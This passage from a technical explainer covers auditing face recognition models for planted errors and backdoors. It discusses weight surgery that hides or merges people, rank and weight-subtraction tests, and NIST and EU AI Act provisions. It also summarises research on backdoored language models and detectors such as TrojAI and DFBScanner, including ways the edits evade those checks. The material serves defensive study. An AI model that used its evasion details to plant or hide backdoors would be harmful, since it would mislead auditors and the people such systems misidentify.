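These algorithms mistake identical twins for the same person more often than the model altered by weight surgery mistook Morgan Freeman for Scarlett Johansson. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that a stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because it would also reject so many genuine pairs that the system would be useless. Algorithms that were better at recognising mugshots were no better at separating same-sex twins. The few that did separate identical twins also failed to match two photographs of the same twin. The algorithms may struggle with twins because many networks shrink or compress images and so lose the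 fine skin texture that might distinguish them.

Twins are common enough to affect an audit. About 3% of babies born in the United States in 2020 were twins or from other multiple births. If 3% of a million people on file were twins, they could form up to 15,000 pairs, and most of the same-sex pairs would keep matching when compared again. The auditor can exclude many of these by checking dates of birth and family records. Repeated matches between two unrelated people who look quite different are much stronger evidence of tampering.

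Duplicate records are another innocent explanation. In the twins data, some people who came back in a later year received a new identification number, so the test counted a false match when an algorithm correctly matched their old and new photographs. In a passport database, the same pattern could come from a clerical error or from one person who holds passports in two names. Someone who compares both sets of photographs can recognise most of these cases.

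The search works only if photographs of both people are on file. At a border, the impostor may be a foreigner who has never applied for a passport from that country. The only possible sign is then a raised FNMR for the victim.

### What NIST's evaluations report

NIST has split its former Face Recognition Vendor Test into two programmes. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests software that verifies or searches for identities, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers other processing of face images. FRTE runs continuously, and NIST lets a developer submit software for one-to-one verification every four months.

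The published results are averages for types of photographs. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that, in the update of 23 January 2026, an algorithm from Entrust ranked 178th for comparing visa with border photographs and 131st for comparing border with kiosk photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the algorithm ROC_020 later had the fourth-lowest FNMR on pairs of mugshots and the fifth-lowest on pairs of border photographs.

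NIST also breaks down some results by group. Its *Face Technology Evaluations* page describes a 2019 report that measured demographic differences in nearly 200 algorithms. The twins study gives results by age group and type of twin. These breakdowns can show that a model works badly for older women, for example, but they do not give an error rate for each individual.

NIST could report, without naming anyone, how many people each algorithm fails to match in all of their comparisons. This would be informative only for people with several photographs, because one failure is unremarkable for someone with a single pair. Even then, the test would reveal a shattered class only if NIST's photographs included the target.

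A good NIST result also applies only to the software that NIST received. The algorithms in the twins study were prototypes not on sale. A developer could submit a clean model, and an employee or intruder could alter the copy that a customer later receives, so the customer would have to test that copy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how it was measured. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, and model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.

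This definition fits a developer who further trains a poisoned public model. It fits less well when someone edits a finished model and the buyer uses it without more training. A broader sentence in the same article requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change their outputs. It may cover an intruder who edits the model, but a provider who plants an error in its own product is not really a third party. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

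The duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for those uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late.

Annex III includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera network used to search a crowd for suspects. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be, so a phone lock or a simple access gate may not be covered.

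A system already in use when the rules take effect must comply with them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force that installs a search system in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before the poisoning rules apply.

Article 15 does not require anyone to measure accuracy person by person, so a provider could state an average FNMR without testing any of the people an attacker is likely to target. Testing named people also means processing their biometric data, which EU law restricts. The 2026 regulation lets more organisations process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but it is unclear whether an error planted against one person would count as bias.

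### Testing the whole system

Many tests use faces that the auditor has already cropped and aligned. These tests measure only the feature extractor, so they miss backdoors in the face detector or the presentation-attack check. Le Roux and colleagues measured how often an all-to-one backdoor in any one of these three networks succeeded against the complete system. They tested 20 combinations of networks and 15 attack scenarios, all using triggers.

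Their measure, the survival rate, multiplies three numbers:

survival rate = detection score × share of faces accepted as live × share of pairs matched

The detection score is the detector's average precision, which measures how reliably it finds the faces that carry the trigger. The second number covers only detected faces, and the third covers only pairs of different people whose faces have passed both earlier stages. The formula includes the first two stages once, so it best describes an attacker whose accomplice has already enrolled.

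In one attack, a trigger makes the tampered detector report the wrong positions for the eyes and other landmarks, so the alignment software produces a distorted face. When the trigger was a faint pattern spread across the face, the detector found 97.4% of the faces, the presentation-attack check accepted 97.6% of those, and the extractor matched 98.3% of the pairs of different people. The survival rate across all three stages was 93.4% (0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983). The check and the extractor were both clean, so an auditor who examined only the extractor would have found nothing wrong with it.

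The table gives more results for the same combination of networks. The column for the part alone shows how often the tampered network did what the attacker wanted when tested by itself.

| Tampered part | Trigger | Success of the part alone | Faces accepted as live | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaces landmarks | Small patch | 99.3% | 35.5% | 29.4% |
| Detector, misplaces landmarks | Pattern across the face | 92.4% | 97.6% | 93.4% |
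| Detector, reports a face where there is none | Patterned square | 92.8% | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| Presentation-attack check | Pattern across the face | 100% | 97.7% | 82.5% |
| Presentation-attack check | Glasses | 100% | 86.6% | 52.5% |
| Presentation-attack check | Small patch | 99.9% | 43.3% | 1.2% |
| Extractor | Small patch | At or near 100% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Extractor | Pattern across the face | At or near 100% | 79.4% | 71.3% |

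Testing parts separately can therefore miss the cause of a false match, as with the tampered detector, or exaggerate the danger. The small patch on the extractor worked almost every time in tests of the extractor alone, but a clean presentation-attack check stopped about four fifths of the faces that carried it.

An attack could still succeed despite the low survival rate of 1.2%, which measures only whether two different people who carry the trigger match each other. A clean extractor mostly ignores a small patch, but the tampered check still accepted 43.3% of the fake faces with the patch as live. An attacker could hold up a printed photograph of an enrolled person with the patch on it, and the clean extractor would probably recognise that person. An auditor should test for this attack separately.

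Results with physical triggers also vary from day to day. The researchers trained an extractor to respond to a sticky note and photographed ten people holding it, nine times over two days. The survival rate was about 70% for photographs from the same day and about 20% for those from different days. An auditor therefore can't rule out a backdoor by trying a suspected trigger once and seeing no false match.

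These experiments did not include targeted errors without a trigger, and they covered impersonation but not attempts to avoid recognition. Someone might still alter a detector so that it fails to detect one person's face, or a presentation-attack check so that it always classifies that face as fake. At a gate, the result would look the same as a shattered class. If the auditor computed the FNMR only from faces that reached the extractor, this person would contribute no pairs and would be missing from the results.

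To avoid this, the auditor should give the complete system uncropped photographs, or preferably live camera images, of each person at risk. The auditor should count every attempt, including those in which the system finds no face or rejects a live person as a fake. By recording the stage at which each attempt fails, the auditor can also identify which of the three networks to examine.

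## Looking for missing directions in the last layer

Weight surgery hides or merges people by removing a direction from embedding space, which leaves a gap in the model's last layer. An auditor with white-box access can look for this gap without photographs or guessing who the target is. An auditor who also has the original weights may be able to work out whose face the edit affects.

### Rank and singular values

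A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix. FaceNet's last linear layer takes 1,792 numbers and outputs 512, so its matrix has 512 rows and 1,792 columns. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each row holds the weights for one output.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. For example, suppose a layer with inputs a and b has outputs a + 2b and 2a + 4b. The second output is always twice the first, so every pair of outputs lies on one line and the rank is 1. If the second output were 2a + 5b, the pair could reach any point in the plane and the rank would be 2.

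Singular values show how strongly a matrix passes on each direction, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. If a layer with two outputs receives every possible input of length 1, its outputs form an ellipse, and the singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. If the inputs are a and b and the outputs are a + 2b and 2a + 4b, the ellipse collapses to a line and the singular values are 5 and 0, so the rank is 1. If the second output is 2a + 4.1b instead, the singular values are 5.08 and 0.02, so the rank is 2 but the ellipse is almost flat.

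FaceNet's last layer has 512 singular values. Standard software computes them within seconds, along with the direction of each axis, called a singular vector.

### The rank test

Training leaves a lot of random variation in the weights, so Zehavi and colleagues expect an untouched last layer to have full rank, which is 512 for FaceNet. Shattering one person or merging two removes one direction, which leaves a rank of 511 and one singular value of zero. The researchers found that the other singular values barely changed, so the auditor has to look for the zero itself. Hiding ten people one after another should produce ten zeros.

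Because of rounding, the zero singular value shows up as a tiny number, typically less than a millionth of the largest. In a random matrix of this shape, the smallest singular value would be about 30% of the largest. The singular values of a trained matrix are less even than those of a random one, but a drop to a millionth would still stand out.

A missing direction can have an innocent cause, such as an engineer compressing the layer to save memory or an output that stopped responding during training. Zehavi and colleagues give no false alarm rate for their test, so an auditor should first run the test on several trusted models of the same type.

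Passing the test is weak evidence that a model is clean, because the same researchers report a variant of weight surgery that passes it. The test also isn't designed to find alterations that remove no direction, such as Dumford and Scheirer's random changes to the first layer.

When the test finds a singular value of zero, the matching singular vector is the removed direction. Every embedding from the altered model is perpendicular to that direction, so everyone in a photograph collection would have a cosine similarity of zero with it. To find out whose direction it was, the auditor needs embeddings from the original model.

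### Subtracting the original weights

Let A be the original matrix, A′ the altered one and u the removed direction, with length 1. For an input x, the original layer outputs Ax. Weight surgery subtracts the part of Ax that points along u. This part is u multiplied by the number uᵀAx, where uᵀ is u written as a row. Since this holds for every input:

A − A′ = u (uᵀA)

The right-hand side is a column of 512 numbers multiplied by a row of 1,792 numbers. Each column of the result is a multiple of u, so the difference has rank 1. Any edit that changes the layer's output along only one direction also produces a rank-1 difference, whatever the rank of the altered matrix. An edit can therefore pass the rank test and still show up clearly in the difference.

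For a shattered class, u is the target's centroid in the original model. The auditor can run a gallery of photographs through the original model and look for the embedding closest to u. No published experiment has tested this step on a face recognition model, so the similarity scores given here are calculated from the geometry.

In a made-up example, the layer has three inputs and three outputs, and the target's centroid u is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then uᵀA is 0.6 times the first row of A plus 0.8 times the second, or (3, 4, 3).

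| Row | Original | Altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 3.2, −2.4, 3.2 | 1.8, 2.4, 1.8 |
| 2 | 0, 5, 0 | −2.4, 1.8, −2.4 | 2.4, 3.2, 2.4 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the altered matrix, row 1 is −4/3 times row 2, so the rank has fallen from 3 to 2. The columns of the difference are 3, 4 and 3 times (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the auditor can take that vector as the centroid. If the gallery holds three people whose embeddings in the original model are (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), (0.80, −0.60, 0) and (0, 0.28, 0.96), their cosine similarities with the centroid are 0.80, 0 and 0.22, so the first person is the likely target. The auditor should ignore the sign of the similarities, because u and −u fit the difference equally well.

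The target should stand out more in 512 dimensions. At the pairwise similarity of 0.70 used earlier, the target's photographs would score about 0.84, while the best match among a million random directions would score about 0.22. Relatives and lookalikes will score higher than random directions, and an identical twin may score as high as the target.

This search needs only one photograph per person, while testing accuracy person by person requires several. The auditor may not need photographs at all for some targets, because a public copy of FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 can include the classification layer from training. That layer holds a direction for each of 8,631 people, many of them celebrities, and the auditor could compare u with those directions too.

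A match is only a lead, which the auditor can confirm by collecting new photographs of the suspected target and measuring the false non-match rate (FNMR). Five independent pairs of photographs are usually enough.

### Finding merged people

For two merged classes, u points along the difference between their centroids. If the centroids are perpendicular, u has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with one and −0.71 with the other. Typical photographs of the two people then score about 0.59 and −0.59.

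Neither person alone explains u, so the auditor has to find a pair whose difference matches it. The auditor can score each person once, then pair the highest scorers with the lowest, which avoids trying every pair.

This could help at a border where the impostor has never been photographed, because the victim would still stand out, with a score of 0.59 compared with 0.22 for the best random match.

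If the attacker has also stretched the embedding space to tighten the merged cone, the difference has rank 2, and its columns lie in a plane that contains both centroids. The auditor can project each embedding onto this plane and measure the projection's length. This length would be about 0.84 for both people, while the largest among a million random directions would be about 0.23. This version doesn't require a search over pairs.

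### Allowing for batch normalisation

In FaceNet, a batch-normalisation layer follows the last linear layer. Once the model is trained, this layer only multiplies each of the 512 outputs by a fixed scale and adds a fixed offset. The auditor should therefore multiply each row of each model's matrix by the matching scale from that model before subtracting.

If batch normalisation doubles the first output in the three-dimensional example, the first row of each stored matrix is half as large as in the table, and the difference between the matrices points along (0.3, 0.8, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8, 0). The cosine between these directions is 0.96, so ignoring the doubling would be harmless here, but more uneven scales could hide the target. Comparing the offsets also helps, because an edit that removes u from the layer's whole output changes them along u too.

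### Honest fine-tuning on top of an edit

A supplier may also have fine-tuned the last layer, or trained it further on new photographs. The difference between its weights and the original weights then includes the planted edit and many legitimate changes. Fine-tuning after the edit can also make the zero singular value positive, so the rank test may no longer work.

How much fine-tuning would hide the edit from subtraction depends on its form. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, studied the effect of adding a rank-one matrix to a large matrix of random noise. Above a certain strength, the rank-one matrix produces a singular value larger than those from the noise, and the corresponding singular vector roughly matches the direction of the rank-one matrix. Below that strength, the largest singular vector contains almost no information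 about that direction.

The table shows what this result implies for a 512 × 1,792 layer if the fine-tuning change is random noise and the original layer is about equally strong in every direction. The size of a matrix here means the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Size of the fine-tuning change, relative to the original matrix | Cosine between the recovered direction and the target's centroid | Typical score of the target's photographs |
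|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 137% or more | About 0 | No better than a stranger's |

Random changes would thus have to be larger than the layer itself to hide the edit. Real fine-tuning makes the edit harder to find because it tends to change a few directions strongly, so the planted direction may not be the largest. The auditor should compare several top singular vectors with the gallery, though some may resemble real people only because the new training data contained many similar faces.

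Experiments on language models show how serious this problem can be. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranked every token, or word fragment, in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acted on it. The rankings from two clean fine-tuned versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal had nothing to do with a backdoor. Khilar then measured how far each token's score exceeded its average in a few clean versions. With this correction, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The corrected test failed against an attacker who trained the model specifically to defeat it.

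An auditor of a face recognition model could take the same precaution by fine-tuning the original several times on ordinary photographs and discounting the directions that change every time.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin came closest to the naming step in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). They took the top singular vectors of the difference between a backdoored language model and its original, and translated each into a ranked list of tokens. The vocabulary serves the same purpose here as the gallery does for faces. Their best method placed a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. By also training control models on the same prompts with normal answers, they found that two apparent detections came from ordinary training.

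Some evidence also comes from models that process images. *ProjLens* (2026) examined backdoors in the projector of a vision-language model, the part that passes image features to the language model. The backdoors depended on a few directions of the weight difference. None of these experiments involved an error aimed at one person's ordinary photographs.

### Edits in several layers

Subtraction identifies the affected person most easily when the edit is in the last layer, because that layer outputs the face embedding. A change in an earlier layer points along a direction in that layer's own activations, which the auditor can't compare with a face embedding. For instance, Dumford and Scheirer's attack would leave scattered changes in the first layer. Subtraction would immediately show that someone had altered these weights, but not whose face was affected.

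Petrowitsch and colleagues faced a similar problem with language models. They multiplied each direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final output, averaged over ordinary text. The most refined version of this matrix improved the weight comparison in all 12 settings. An auditor could estimate a similar matrix for a face recognition model from ordinary photographs. This is untested, though, and the average may miss an effect that appears for only one person.

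The weight difference can contain at most as many independent directions as the embedding space has dimensions. Öztürk and colleagues made a model forget 1,000 people, so in a 512-dimensional embedding space, the weight difference could not give each person an independent direction.

The comparison also depends on the order in which the weights are stored. Converting a model to another file format can reorder the units of a layer without changing any match decision. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this reordering hid backdoors from their weight-based methods, because the difference became large in every direction. An auditor would first have to put the units back in matching order.

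### Working without the original

Detection from the weights is much less reliable without the original model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitored backdoored language models using the top singular vectors of the difference between each model's weights and the original's. They flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggers, with a false alarm rate below 1%. When they analysed the weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

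In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered planted content without the original matrix. They studied edits that change a single fact in a language model, such as the name of Germany's chancellor. Their decoder read the new answer from the altered weights with 99.4% accuracy for GPT2-XL and 91.2% for Qwen2.5. However, they trained it on 600 altered matrices whose answers they knew. An auditor would need the original matrix, or something very close to it, to make such a training set.

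Another obstacle is that weight surgery takes a component away, while the fact edits added a strong new one to the matrix. In GPT2-XL, the component with the largest singular value was almost identical to the edit. After weight surgery, there is no strong new component for a decoder to read.

Several altered copies of the same model may substitute for the original. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) assumed that each copy equals a shared matrix plus its own low-rank change. They alternated between estimating the shared matrix and estimating the changes until the estimates converged. Using five fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer, a type of image-recognition network, they recovered a model that behaved almost exactly like the original.

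Weight surgery also makes a low-rank change, so two customers with differently altered copies could compare them for clues about who is hidden. If each copy hides a different person, the difference between the two matrices has rank 2, and its columns lie in a plane that contains both centroids. Each copy still recognises the person hidden by the other, so the customers could use both copies to search a gallery. If the supplier gave them the same file, the difference is zero and they learn nothing from it.

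### Establishing which model is the original

Subtracting the wrong model can mislead an auditor. An unrelated model differs from the audited one in every direction, and if the original already contains the planted error, the error cancels out.

If a supplier doesn't name the original model, the auditor can compare the suspect model with public models and look for one that differs only in the last layer. Weight surgery leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so their weights should exactly match those of the public source model.

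The auditor then has to check that the downloaded copy is genuine. Comparing its hash with the published one shows whether the two files are identical. One public software package for FaceNet makes this check for its face detection networks but not for the recognition model itself. A matching hash does not show who published the file, and an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the model and its hash.

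A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, that signs models of any size and format. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a foundation model is usually not the one that deploys it. Sigstore is an open-source system that links signatures to login identities, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user checks a model against the identity its publisher claims. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, extends the idea to tamper-proof records about a model.

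A valid signature does not mean that a model is clean. Someone who alters a public model can sign the result under their own name, and the signature will verify. An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data, one of the supply-chain risks that *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes. For a weight comparison, the most useful record would name the parent model and include the parent publisher's signature.

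Suppliers often round weights to fewer digits so that a model runs faster, and the rounded file no longer matches the original's hash or signature. In a 2026 internet draft, which is a proposal and not a standard, Sharif describes separate signatures for full-precision and rounded weights. Rounding to 8 bits typically changes a matrix by about 1% of its size, so according to the calculation for random changes, subtraction should still reveal a planted direction.

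An auditor could also try to reproduce the model by repeating its training with the same data, code and random starting values. Retraining a whole network takes a lot of computation, and tiny numerical differences between computers can grow until the two sets of weights no longer correspond. Reproduction is more practical when a supplier claims to have fine-tuned only the last layer of a public model. In FaceNet that layer has 917,504 weights, about 3% of the model, so the auditor can repeat the fine-tuning with little computation and compare the results. A strong direction that appears only in the supplier's version would need an explanation. If the supplier's data was poisoned, however, both versions would contain the same error and the comparison would not reveal it.

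## Learning what clean weights look like

An auditor who can't find the original model can compare the suspect model's weights with those of many other models. One approach describes how clean models vary and flags any model outside that range. Another trains a classifier on clean and backdoored models. Neither needs photographs of the people at risk, but what each can detect depends on the models used to build it. The main experiments used only backdoors with triggers.

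### Modelling the variation between clean networks

A network trained twice on the same photographs ends up with different weights each time, partly because training takes the photographs in random order. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, treat this variation as normal and look for networks whose weights fall outside it. They tested the idea on FaceNet's last linear layer, the 512 by 1,792 matrix that weight surgery alters.

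The auditor first trains several clean networks, 18 in this experiment, and collects the columns of their last layers. Each column holds the 512 weights that connect one input to the embedding, and the 18 networks provide 32,256 columns in total. The auditor can also collect the rows, 512 from each network, and analyse them separately.

Principal component analysis then shortens these lists of numbers. It finds the directions in which the lists vary most and keeps just enough of them to preserve 95% of the variation. In FaceNet, this reduced each column from 512 numbers to 76 and each row from 1,792 to 297.

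The auditor then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the columns as a set of clouds, each densest at its centre. Cloud i has a centre μᵢ, a spread Cᵢ and a weight ωᵢ, the share of columns that belong to it. A suspect network with columns x₁, x₂ and so on receives the score:

log L = Σⱼ log( Σᵢ ωᵢ N(xⱼ; μᵢ, Cᵢ) )

Here N(xⱼ; μᵢ, Cᵢ) is the density of cloud i at the point xⱼ. The inner sum is the likelihood of one column, and the outer sum combines all the columns. The auditor flags the network if its score is below a chosen threshold.

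For example, suppose a layer has two columns of one number each. In clean networks, the first number is close to 2 and the second close to 5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A suspect network with values 2.1 and 4.9 is one standard deviation off in each column and looks normal. If its second value were 5.4, four standard deviations off, its likelihood would be about 1,800 times lower. The real score combines 1,792 columns, so many small deviations can count as much as one large one.

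### A perfect score on a small test

Unnervik and Marcel trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored networks on CASIA-WebFace, which has 494,414 images of 10,575 people. They fitted the mixture to 18 of the clean networks and kept the other 12 for testing. Each backdoored network had a one-to-one backdoor with a digital trigger and a randomly chosen impostor and victim. The triggers included a flower, a white square and a checkerboard, and their positions varied.

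The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. The method reached 1.0 with both rows and columns, so every one of the 22 backdoored networks looked more suspicious than any of the 12 clean ones.

With so few networks, the error rates are uncertain. Even if a detector raises no false alarm on 12 clean networks, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 22%, since a detector with that rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.78¹²) of raising none. Similarly, a detector that finds all 22 backdoors could still miss up to 13% of similar ones. These limits assume that the threshold was fixed before the test. An AUC of 1.0 shows only that some threshold would have separated the two groups, and the researchers had too few networks to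 choose one on separate data.

The networks were also unusually easy to compare, because they all started from the same pretrained FaceNet and the researchers retrained only the last linear layer and the batch normalisation after it. The researchers therefore knew where any backdoor had to be, which an auditor usually would not.

Unnervik and Marcel tried 12 numbers of clouds, from 1 to 3,000, and compared them using a standard criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises extra clouds. The best number was 1,792 for the columns and 512 for the rows, exactly the numbers of columns and rows in one network. The shared starting point probably also explains this result, because if each column stays close to its pretrained value, its 18 copies will form a cloud of their own. Unnervik and Marcel instead take the result as a sign that training leads to similar weights despite its randomness.

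In that case, the method mainly measures whether a column has moved further from its starting point than it would under clean fine-tuning. This improves on subtracting the original weights because it accounts for normal changes. It may not work on an extractor trained from scratch, whose whole embedding space can be rotated relative to FaceNet's. Rotation preserves cosine similarities, and therefore match decisions, but it changes every column, so the detector could flag a clean model.

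Another possible weakness is that training gave extra weight to mistakes on the impostor and the victim. If the clean networks were trained without this weighting, the weighting could account for part of the difference the detector found.

The method works on a feature extractor without class outputs because it examines the layer that produces the embedding. It also needs no examples of attacks, so it could in principle flag a targeted error, but the experiment included no targeted errors.

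This method might miss weight surgery. If the layer is about equally strong in every direction, removing one of 512 directions changes a typical column by only about 4% of its length. If the removed direction lies mostly outside the 76 that principal component analysis keeps, the analysis discards most of that change before scoring. The rank test checks for the missing direction directly and doesn't require any clean networks.

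### Classifiers trained on thousands of models

A Gaussian mixture flags anything unusual, including harmless differences. Meta neural analysis, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a classifier on both clean and backdoored networks so that it learns which differences indicate a backdoor. Each training example is a whole network, so the classifier needs a large collection of networks.

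The largest such effort was TrojAI, which began in 2020 as a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its results. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, and divided them into rounds by task. Research teams used some of the models to develop detectors, and NIST ran the finished detectors on models the teams had never seen.

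The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights. Their tasks included classifying images, finding objects in photographs, answering questions, detecting malware and steering simulated robots. In the early image rounds, the models classified objects such as traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons or filters that recoloured the whole picture. None of the listed rounds involved face recognition.

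One team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest weight and the singular values, and gave them to a standard classifier. Another team compared individual weights, usually after subtracting those of a reference model. The table shows the AUC of each approach and the best result from any other method in the second team's comparison.

| Round | Layer statistics | Individual weights | Best other method |
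|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | Not given | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | Not given | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Simulated navigation, fixed layout | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Simulated navigation, random layout | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the 2023 object detection round, comparing individual weights was barely better than guessing, although the same approach had worked well on object detectors six months earlier. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis became less reliable as models grew, because a large network has more room for small changes that add up to a backdoor.

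Fine-tuning models from a shared starting point made detection easier here too. On models trained from random starting weights, comparing weights position by position gave an AUC of 0.54 for handwritten digits and 0.44 for traffic signs. The same unit can end up in a different position each time a network is trained, so this comparison means little. Sorting the weights by size within each block removed the dependence on position and raised the AUC to 0.87 and 0.90. On fine-tuned models, where positions correspond, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80.

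An auditor of face recognition models would need to know whether the supplier fine-tuned a public extractor or trained a new one, because the two cases call for different classifiers, or at least different ways of preparing the weights.

### How well the detectors carried over

To check whether detectors had learned general signs of tampering, Reese and colleagues ran them on models from other rounds. They used three image classification rounds, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. Detectors built for the first round did somewhat worse on the second and poorly on the third. No detector built for the second round worked well on the third.

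One team's third-round detectors carried over better than earlier detectors had. They worked well on the first round and reasonably well on the second, perhaps because the team had by then seen all three kinds of model. Another team's third-round detectors did not carry over to either earlier round. All three rounds used image classifiers with triggers, so moving to a face extractor without a trigger would be a much larger step.

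Performance also depended on the kind of trigger. In the September 2022 image classification round, accuracy on backdoored models fell by more than 20% when none of their triggers was a whole-image filter.

A further experiment used models that the organisers had left out because the triggers worked too rarely. For question answering, most detectors still performed well, and the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. For language models, the four detectors that had scored 1.0 in the official test gave widely varying results on these weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. This comparison used only 12 of the weaker models, but it shows that a perfect score can depend on how the organisers selected the test set.

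The programme's definition of a backdoor matters even more for targeted errors. Reese and colleagues define a trojan, their word for a backdoor, as behaviour that a specific trigger activates. They note that if a network consistently misclassifies one category of ordinary input, it is hard to tell whether someone planted the error or the network was just badly trained.

The organisers therefore chose models with high accuracy, and the teams built filters to remove false alarms, many of which came from ordinary misclassification. But a shattered class also produces consistent errors on ordinary photographs. So TrojAI's detectors had no examples of targeted errors to learn from, and some of the filters might have discarded evidence of one.

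The layer statistics do not require class outputs, so an auditor could compute them for a face extractor. One of them, the condition number, is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and it becomes very large when weight surgery removes a direction. If none of the models used to train a classifier had a missing direction, the classifier might not have learned to use the condition number, and even an extreme value might not change its output.

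### Testing the final layer without photographs

Some detectors look for one abnormal class in the final classification layer, without using input images or a large classifier. Each row of weights in that layer produces the score for one class. A trigger that works on any image has to raise the score of its target class for many different inputs. In most common networks the inputs to this layer are never negative, so training can raise that score by increasing the weights in the target's row.

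One TrojAI team added up the weights in each row and applied Dixon's Q test, which checks whether the largest value is an outlier. The test divides the gap between the two largest values by the full range. If the sums for five classes are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.9, the gap is 1.7 and the range is 2.0, so Q is 0.85. A value close to 1 means one class has a much larger sum than the others, relative to the full range.

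This signal is not always present, because some triggers mainly raise the target's bias (a fixed number added to its score) or change the spread of its weights. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) therefore introduces DFBScanner, a detector that combines up to 62 indicators. The detector gives each class an anomaly score and compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean models. If the cosine similarity between the patterns is too low, it flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the likely target.

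The researchers compared it with earlier detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. Of the four earlier detectors in the table, DQ checks for an unusually high average weight, and the other three feed artificial inputs into the network.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1 millisecond |
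| DQ | 64.1% | 11.4% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59% | 1.7 hours |
| MM-BD | 38.7% | 21.4% | 8 minutes |
| FreeEagle | 37.9% | 12.4% | 10 minutes |

BARBIE's many false alarms may come from variation among the clean models, which the researchers trained from different random starts. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner still found 97.2% of the backdoors, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 4.2%.

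That difference matters to a website that hosts many models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, scanning 100,000 models at the higher rate would flag about 97 backdoored models and 4,200 clean ones. A fast scan could still help choose which models to examine more closely.

DFBScanner needs no photographs, but to get its best results, Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to select indicators and set thresholds for each architecture and dataset. When they selected settings using only half of the attack types, DFBScanner still found 88% to 100% of the backdoors, depending on the dataset.

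It can also work without labelled examples by looking for outliers in a batch of similar models. In one test it found 51 of 54 backdoored models among 382 clean ones, with no false alarms. The batch has to consist mostly of clean models with the same architecture and training data, which a company that has downloaded a single face extractor would not have.

The detector's weakness is that it reads only the final layer. When Yu and colleagues tested it on backdoored models with the same final layer as a clean model, it detected 11.7% of them on a dataset of everyday objects and 2.5% on one of traffic signs. Keeping the final layer unchanged reduced the models' accuracy modestly, by two to three percentage points.

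A deployed face extractor has no classification layer for DFBScanner to inspect. Even where a public model still includes one, weight surgery changes only the embedding layer before it, so DFBScanner would give the original and altered models the same result.

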